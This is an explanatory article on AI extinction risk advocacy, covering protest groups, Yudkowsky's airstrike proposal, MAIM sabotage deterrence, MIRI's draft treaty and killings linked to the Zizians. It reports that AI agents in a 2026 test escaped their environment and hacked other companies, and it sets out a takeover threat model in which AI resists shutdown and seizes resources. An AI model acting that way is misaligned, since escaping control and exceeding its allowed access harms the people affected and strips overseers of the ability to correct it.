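# Radical tactics in AI risk advocacy and the debate over extremism

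## The AI extinction argument, the groups and the range of tactics

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, forums and campaigners who work on this and other catastrophic risks. Its members mostly publish research, sign letters, brief legislators and hold small demonstrations. A few people who share their fear have gone further. Since 2023, a prominent writer has called for states to enforce a ban with airstrikes, activists have locked the doors of an AI company's office, and others have gone on hunger strike. In April 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

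### The argument and its deadline

The argument concerns superintelligence: AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In outline it runs like this.

1. Companies are trying to build it. Many of the leading ones have said so openly, as the drafters of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, pointed out.
2. It could arrive abruptly. Once AI does the research that produces stronger AI, which then does the same again, capability may grow faster than anyone can check it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI.
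3. Nobody knows how to give such a system the right aims reliably. Developers train modern AI on data and rewards and do not write its goals line by line, so they find out what it pursues largely by watching it behave.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that nobody can switch off and that controls more resources. A system far more capable than people, with aims that are somewhat wrong, would have reason to push people aside, and they could not stop it. Human deaths could then be a side effect, with no malice involved.

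Experts disagree about what the risk looks like and how likely any version of it is, as UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes, and estimates vary widely. Near one end, the organisers of a Washington march write on their *March to Stop Superintelligence* page that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with something like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they are not exaggerating. The march shares its website with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades, a figure that campaigners quote in PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objects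 to treating AI as a roll of the dice. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that good choices can make it very small.

Events in 2026 gave the third step some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their closed environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but still fall far short of extinction. The incident is much better evidence that developers cannot yet control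 their systems than that losing control would kill everyone.

Someone who accepts the argument has little time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He observed that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If the argument is right, a law passed after the loss of control is worthless, and the fourth step leaves no second attempt. Competition makes the problem worse because each company has a reason to keep going whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios had in mind. Campaigners at PauseAI acknowledge that some frightened people have lost faith in the democratic process altogether.

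Believing that the threat is urgent does not settle which tactics to use. If any developer anywhere could end the world, shutting one office in San Francisco would do little to prevent it. Only governments acting together could stop every developer, which seems to favour whatever tactics persuade governments. Advocates of blockades reply that disruption is what makes the public and its governments pay attention. Most people in the movement have sided with persuasion so far. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) reported in December a gap between advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

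### How far a demand goes and how far a tactic goes

People use the word "radical" for two different things in this debate.

One way campaigners differ is in what they demand. The mildest demand is for transparency rules that require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Progressively stronger demands are for outside inspectors, limits on the speed of development, a temporary pause, and a prohibition that lasts until certain conditions hold. The strongest is for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

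The other is the tactic, which ranges from lobbying and petitions through legal protest, civil disobedience and property damage to violence against people. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political cause, with acceptance of the legal consequences. Some tactics are hard to place in this order. A hunger strike can be legal and endangers only the striker, yet few people would call it milder than a sit-in. "Direct action" covers any protest that tries to stop or disrupt an activity itself instead of asking others to stop it, so it can fall at several points on the scale. Every group described below professes nonviolence, but they differ on whether it rules out obstruction and property damage.

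How radical a person's demands are does not determine how radical their tactics are. Someone can want a permanent worldwide ban and only write to legislators, and someone else could smash a window over a modest disclosure rule. As for the demands themselves, Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, argued in a group press release quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that people in the industry might think a pause radical, but "it is not radical amongst the general public", and neither is stopping development for good.

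Polling gives this partial support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a US survey together with the October 2025 statement. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The survey deserves some caution because the institute was promoting a prohibition at the time. Its president, Max Tegmark, also overstated the result when he announced that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, since declining to endorse the status quo is a weaker position than opposing a race. Still, a conditional ban is plainly not a fringe demand, though majority support for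 it does not show whether the same people would tolerate a blockade, let alone an attack.

Some critics doubt that the two scales are as independent in practice as they are in logic. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told the same reporter that groups seeking a pause or regulation are clearly distinct from those that want to eradicate technology by force. These claims are compatible, since Weiss-Blatt describes how a message affects some of its hearers, while Lubrano classifies groups by what they want.

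### The slowdown demand moves into the mainstream

Opinion on how much to demand has shifted a good deal since 2023. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, signed early on, and the total later passed 30,000. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* notes that the companies ignored the letter. It also gives the standard objection to a pause, which is that if the careful developers pause alone, they hand the lead to less careful ones.

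Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The statement, reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It ranks priorities and gives no probabilities, though press accounts often report that the executives rated the dangers as equal. It includes no call to stop any activity.

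The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, it had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. The total kept growing afterwards.

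In 2026 the demand also came from inside AI companies. On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. On July 28 employees of AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all of them at companies building frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found more than 1,200 a day later, including Amodei.

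The signatories worded their request cautiously. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open whether anyone should use them (letter reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that the signatories did not agree among themselves. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were blunter, writing in a September letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

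Amodei's first essay followed on September 12, days after a researcher had quit Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. "We must slow the pace", Amodei wrote, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and the July break-in had shown what badly aligned agents could do. Amodei still thought that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had "made little sense" at the time, because researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones then available, just as they would learn little about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The essay proposed three steps: evaluators embedded inside companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk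 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed on the need for a slower pace. President Trump did not agree and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The second essay, on November 30, came with news that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing in general. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

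By then the demand had spread well beyond AI specialists. The partners of an October 20 walkout advertised in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included the nurses' union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. So wanting AI to slow down no longer marks anyone as an extremist, if it ever did. The protest groups still want considerably more than the executives offer, and a "slowdown", a "pause" and a "ban" are different policies.

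### PauseAI, Stop AI and the quarrel over breaking the law

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman traces its name to the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published that March. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since become a network of local organisations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

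PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Its founder, Holly Elmore, runs it from Berkeley. She trained as an evolutionary biologist and previously worked on wild animal welfare. PauseAI US seeks a global treaty banning smarter-than-human AI until it can be made safe, and federal and state safeguards in the meantime.

Both groups pair these far-reaching demands with very tame tactics. Participants in a PauseAI protest pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and report threatening behaviour. A clause headed "Action over doom" commits them to constructive talk about solutions. PauseAI counts property damage as violence. It also forbids volunteers to do anything illegal or disruptive, such as trespassing, barricading gates or chaining themselves to doors. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement on nonviolence and lawfulness. According to its public statement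 of November 2025, organisers vet the signs, reject some, such as those that show blood, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

PauseAI has moral and strategic reasons for the rules. Its leaders call violence wrong in itself. In its protest code, the group describes violence as the quickest way to undermine its message, and in its statement of values it reminds members that outsiders often dismiss their concerns as crazy, so they must take extra care not to appear so. After the attack on Altman's home, the leaders also argued in PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

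Some early members found this far too timid. In February 2024, PauseAI US worked with Kirchner's protest group, No AGI, on a lawful demonstration outside OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is these activists' usual term for smarter-than-human AI.) Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, another activist associated with PauseAI, wanted to go further and chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore refused. "I kicked them out", she told Goldman, and in 2024 the two men founded Stop AI. Reichstadter had engaged in civil disobedience before, climbing a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

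This account of the break comes mainly from Elmore's side, which has good reason to stress its distance from Stop AI. But Stop AI's own documents support its main points. In its founding proposal, Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and asks governments for a permanent ban on AGI to prevent extinction, mass job loss and other harms. PauseAI wants a halt only until AI is safe, so the groups differed in their demands as well as their tactics.

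Before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, a Stop AI organiser argued in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could be a thorn in OpenAI's side and draw public attention, but that many other communities would then have to do the rest. This was more modest than the group's press release, which had claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser also wrote that Stop AI refuses to work with anyone who has non-peaceful plans. The blockades that followed led to arrests and a trial. In April 2026, Stop AI said that it had removed both founders the previous year and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence in action and speech.

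Stop the AI Race, the newest of the groups, returned to marching. In March 2026, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand that Amodei publicly commit to a pause, then walked to OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Michaël Trazzi, an organizer, told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction, and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history, according to Futurism. A London march that PauseAI UK helped organize in February had drawn about 300. About two dozen people came when Stop the AI Race rallied outside a San Francisco technology conference on September 17, five days after Amodei's first essay, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

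## The 2023 proposal to enforce an AI ban by airstrike

On March 29, 2023, TIME published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risk from superintelligence. Yudkowsky had been warning about that risk for some twenty years. The article was his alternative to the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which he did not sign and thought understated the danger and asked for too little. His demand was among the most far-reaching in this debate, although writing an article is among the mildest tactics. The article became notorious because he spelled out what enforcement might involve.

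### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that superhuman AI can be expected to kill everyone. The field took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he guesses that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He therefore considers a six-month pause better than nothing but far from enough to solve the problem.

His demands follow in this order:

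1. Governments halt new large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. The halt is indefinite and worldwide, and governments and militaries get no exemption. Yudkowsky would consider sparing AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop even that if it complicated matters.
2. They shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do the training, and cap the computing power that anyone may use. The cap falls over the years as better methods get more out of the same hardware.
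3. They sign multinational agreements at once, so that the banned work cannot move abroad, and they track every GPU sold.
4. If intelligence services find that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, the members fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. They should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
5. Diplomats say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

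The airstrike clause concerns a country that never joined the agreement. Anyone who hears only that Yudkowsky wants to enforce a treaty will probably assume that the target had signed it, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

If one data centre anywhere can kill everyone, as Yudkowsky argues, a ban that countries can escape by not signing protects nobody. Some clause for enforcing the ban against non-signatories is therefore hard to avoid. But his premise alone does not justify an airstrike. Intelligence services must also be able to recognise a dangerous cluster, the strike must stop the project permanently, and milder pressure must have failed first. He says very little about these conditions in the article.

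### The reaction and Yudkowsky's reply

Readers in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI safety belong to it. One reader was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The reader thought it was time for the community to heed its own warnings against naive utilitarianism, or doing wild things because a calculation seems to favour them.

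VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* told readers that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research, though he had not written that. The headline is fairer than the text, because he did put preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which makes nuclear war the lesser evil. VICE also raised the serious objection that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, it would start a war. It noted that the Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and doubted that the response to an airstrike on San Antonio would be any calmer.

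Yudkowsky replied on Twitter over the next two days. He answered the charge that he had called for violence by saying that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that honest writers say so. He said an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people, and invited critics to argue that his treaty was not worth those harms. He thought calling it "violence" was hysterical and might even encourage actual terrorism.

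Yudkowsky later clarified the article's position on nuclear weapons. He wanted to preserve the taboo on using them first and was proposing a conventional strike, even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. In his example, Britain, the United States and China agree that large training runs could kill everyone, but Russia builds a cluster anyway. He argued that the allies should tell Russia well in advance that they would destroy the cluster, because he blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about what would make countries fight.

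This answers part of VICE's objection. The plan puts the United States and China on the same side and tries to avoid a strike by one on the other. But Yudkowsky gave little reason to think China would join, beyond advising the United States to show that it was not seeking an advantage. He did not expect anyone to adopt the policy. He called it a horrible last resort and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

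### Force by states and violence by individuals

Yudkowsky's defence depends on a distinction between lawful and unlawful force. He gave the example of zoning rules that stop people from building homes. He thinks these rules are wrong and admits that the state ultimately backs them with guns, but he argues that shooting a city councillor who enforces them would still harm society. He did not treat the distinction as absolute, writing that lawful force can be bad and that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay that followed the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, he defended the distinction by arguing that people in a well-run state can predict official violence and avoid it by following known rules, which they cannot do with a stranger who decides to attack them.

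Two other considerations, effectiveness and accountability, support him. A coalition of great powers could conceivably close every large data centre in the world, whereas a lone attacker can at most damage one company while the others carry on. Governments in an alliance also have to persuade each other that a threat is real, and they answer afterwards for getting it wrong. A private attacker assesses the threat, decides how to respond and carries out the attack on his own.

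A strike on a country outside the treaty does well on some of these tests and badly on others. If the alliance had announced its policy, the country could predict the strike, and it could avoid it by not building the cluster. But the country never consented. Citizens of a democracy have some say in the laws they dislike, and a state that signs a treaty accepts its penalties. A non-signatory had no say in the rule and did not accept its penalties, so from its point of view a foreign air force is enforcing a rule it rejected. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal was "extraordinary".

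That concession weakens his argument more than he seems to allow. The UN Charter permits states to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it is doubtful that building a data centre counts as an attack that triggers self-defence. A strike on a non-signatory would therefore be force by states, but not clearly lawful. It would still differ from a firebombing because it would be public, announced and subject to argument among governments, but lawfulness cannot fully explain the difference.

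A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that state force is not the same as predictable force. Many states use violence capriciously, the commenter argued, and when the English Parliament fought Charles I, it claimed legitimacy because it kept to norms that the Crown was breaking. This is a good reason not to trust every government with airstrikes, but it gives much less support to lone attackers, whose violence is about as unpredictable as it gets.

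Nuclear escalation is a separate problem, because even lawful force can be a terrible idea. Some critics imagined the roles reversed, with China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. Washington would almost certainly refuse, partly for fear of the next ultimatum, and might speed up its AI programme and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or start a war. The same critics pointed out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could use many other tools, such as cutting off a defiant country's supply of chips.

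How much nuclear risk is worth accepting depends largely on how likely extinction is otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain, so he can accept a sizeable chance of nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Someone with a lower estimate has less reason to accept that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent but add a 5 percent chance of nuclear war. A person could reasonably reject that trade and still find a 10 percent risk of extinction intolerable. A reader can therefore share much of Yudkowsky's fear, and want a ban, without accepting his fifth demand.

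The distinction also fails in practice when readers miss it. Within days, VICE misreported the proposed conventional strike as a nuclear threat, and Yudkowsky has since complained that people wrongly attribute the phrase "bombing datacenters" to him. Some critics claim that his rhetoric incites attacks, which he denies. He can fairly say that his words "rogue" and "airstrike" point to action by states rather than by individual bombers, but it was predictable that people would remember the airstrike.

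### Osirak and other precedents

Yudkowsky cited the 1981 Israeli airstrike that destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent for striking a country that has not agreed to a ban. He argued that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The case fits his proposal imperfectly. No alliance had announced in advance that it would bomb reactors. Israel acted alone, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The treaty positions were also reversed, since Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not. Iraq continued its efforts in secret after the raid, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

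A commenter in the forum thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to attack but rejected the comparison. Many experts once expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. States used force to prevent that spread, but they never adopted a treaty "to bomb anyone we think has a reactor". The commenter feared that formally approving such strikes would be incendiary and set a bad precedent.

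MIRI's researchers have since collected more cases of states sabotaging or bombing facilities to keep a rival from acquiring a technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. It also cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases don't show what happens when the target can answer with a nuclear strike, which is the situation Yudkowsky explicitly asked governments to face.

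Data centres were attacked in 2026 as part of a war involving Iran, not to stop superintelligence. On March 1 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, for the view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages that affected banking and payments. Striking a cluster that only trains AI would avoid disrupting services like these, but an attacker would have to know that the cluster did nothing else.

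### Sabotage as deterrence: the 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*

Two years after the TIME article, three people with much better access to governments than its author described a world in which data centers would also be at risk. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name that plays on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

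The argument does not depend on believing that AI will kill everyone. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might invent weapons that let it dominate its rivals and escape nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the system, and its rivals would suffer the consequences too. Because those rivals could not trust its promises, they would have strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could do so because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide and defend. If every state knows this, each should hold back from a bid for dominance.

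In the threatened escalation, a worried state starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss these steps beforehand, so that nobody skips straight to physical attacks by mistake, and to build data centres far from cities. They deny advocating attacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues' paper predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they do.

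In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis compared Yudkowsky's airstrike line with MAIM. Both proposals depend on a credible threat to destroy a data centre in another country, but their justifications are nearly opposite. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool, and he wanted the great powers to act together because they would otherwise all die. MAIM assumes an arms race and relies on each side's fear of the other. It requires no treaty, so it avoids the problem of countries that refuse to sign one. If Yudkowsky's proposal is extreme because it contemplates bombing data centres, then so is the MAIM strategy paper by a former head of Google, which analysts treated as a contribution to defence policy and examined for weaknesses.

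Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, visible and easy to trace, and because retaliation is almost sure to succeed. By contrast, they say, AI progress comes in small steps, so a rival never knows which one justifies an attack. A state can also rebuild a bombed data centre or move the work elsewhere. The threat to strike may also be a bluff. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation.

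Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a government threatened with a strike has little to lose by continuing its AI programme. It loses the programme if it gives in, and also if it defies the threat and is hit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects could become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, which would leave only missile strikes and their risk of nuclear war.

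Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had written about it. Their red line is a fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI without human help. Abecassis had warned that this process might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. They also argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage in response is self-defence.

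The reply argues persuasively that a race is dangerous, but less persuasively that threats would make it safer. Deterrence requires rivals to notice in time that the line is being crossed, and fully automated research happens inside a company's computers, where a foreign government can see it only through spies. Some analysts would rather reduce the need for threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. That might help against a hostile state with a powerful tool, but it would not help against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

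### The book and MIRI's draft treaties

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, which is accompanied by a draft treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces the treaty's first article, which bars members from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances toward it. Like the 2023 proposal, the article also covers states that have not joined, though in milder language. Members must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such work in those states.

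Two months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the fullest version. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, inspects data centres and restricts research, possibly for decades. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (roughly $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

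These numerical limits address one of the objections to MAIM, because an inspector can count chips far more easily than a spy can tell whether AIs are designing their successors. But a fixed limit would become less effective as algorithms improve. The proposal cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below the 10²² threshold in a little over four years. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and no air force can enforce a ban on those. The proposal would therefore also outlaw research into better algorithms, which it acknowledges is controversial and normally a bad idea.

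Under Article XII, "Protective Actions", a member with credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. These measures are a last resort, and except in emergencies, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The member must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. An executive council reviews every action afterwards.

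This is much more careful than one sentence in a magazine, and it supplies some of the accountability that separates state force from private violence, but some of the old difficulties remain. Article XII covers countries that never joined, and countries that have withdrawn remain liable to attack if they resume the work. The legal basis given for pre-emptive action is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, a reading that a targeted country would surely dispute. Members promise not to treat a proper strike as aggression, but that promise does not bind the country being attacked. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so the two states best able to carry out strikes would also judge them. Members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so military aims could override that protection.

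Scher and colleagues explain why they spell all this out when similar agreements often leave it unsaid. They think the threat holds the agreement together and is more effective when stated plainly, which was also Yudkowsky's view in 2023. In response to the charge of authoritarianism, they accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise computing, but they think letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be worse.

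*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* identifies a gap in the book's case. Even if superintelligence would kill everyone, it does not follow that this treaty is the best way to prevent that, or that governments must adopt it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for both claims far less fully than they argue for the danger. MIRI's longer draft partly supports the first claim by comparing the treaty with shorter pauses, defensive technology and automated safety research. MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then working up to the full agreement in stages.

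## The Zizians and the killings linked to them

Yudkowsky reserved force for governments, but if prosecutors in three states are right, some people who had absorbed his writing used it themselves. Between November 2022 and January 2025, six people died in violence that authorities link to a small group around Ziz LaSota, a former member of the Bay Area scene where much of the worry about AI took shape. Two of the six came from the group itself. Police and journalists call its members Zizians. They reject the name and deny having a leader or being a group, so calling someone a member means only that prosecutors or reporters have placed them in it.

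### From the rationalist scene to the 2019 protest

The rationalists are a loose community, strongest around San Francisco and on the web forum LessWrong, who try to reason more accurately and to act on the results. Many joined because of Yudkowsky's essays and fiction, and the danger from AI was one of their central concerns. LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, read LessWrong and moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques and has close ties to MIRI.

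In 2017 she began recruiting people to live on boats, partly to escape Bay Area rents. The boats were too hard to maintain, and some of the group moved into trailers and converted box trucks on land in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. The land's owner, Curtis Lind, had met them when he docked in the same harbour.

By then LaSota had turned against the institutions she had hoped to join. She and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against transgender women (most of the group are transgender or non-binary), misusing donors' money and ignoring animals in their plans for AI. In November 2019, LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others protested at a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County, some of them in robes and masks. After an emergency call, police wrongly believed the protesters were armed. Children were staying at the site for another event. Police responded forcefully, with a SWAT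 team, and arrested all four protesters.

The protesters accused CFAR staff of calling in a false report and sued the county for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but a court dismissed the suit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges. That person says they broke with the others in 2022, before the first death, and no report connects that person to the killings.

### Six deaths in just over two years

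The first death arose from a dispute over rent. Members of the group allegedly stopped paying Lind during the pandemic, and he sued. Lind said that on November 15, 2022, several people called him over to fix a water leak and then stabbed him dozens of times, blinding him in one eye. Lind, who was 80, shot two of them, killing Borhanian. California prosecutors charged two survivors, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over both the attack and Borhanian's death, arguing that the attackers had provoked the shooting. Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty.

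Six weeks later, on New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko in their Pennsylvania home. Their estranged daughter, Michelle, had started talking to LaSota that year. Days after the funeral, police found her at a hotel with LaSota and another associate, Daniel Blank (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to authorities, LaSota had faked her death the previous August to escape the charges from the 2019 protest. She refused to answer questions, and police charged her with hindering the investigation. She was released on bail and later stopped coming to court.

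The next death came two years later, on January 17, 2025, when someone fatally stabbed Lind outside his property. He had been due to testify against Dao and Leatham. Prosecutors allege that Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, lay in wait and killed him to stop his testimony, according to Open Vallejo (2025).

On January 20, Border Patrol agents stopped a car on an interstate in northern Vermont. The occupants were Teresa Youngblut, who appears to have applied for a marriage licence with Snyder, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German former trader whom court papers call Felix. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont* alleges that Youngblut got out and opened fire without warning. Agent David Maland died. Another agent fired back, wounding Youngblut and killing Bauckholt, according to a government statement in Butler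 Eagle's *Woman connected to the Zizians fired the bullet*. Michelle Zajko had allegedly lied to a dealer to buy guns the pair carried.

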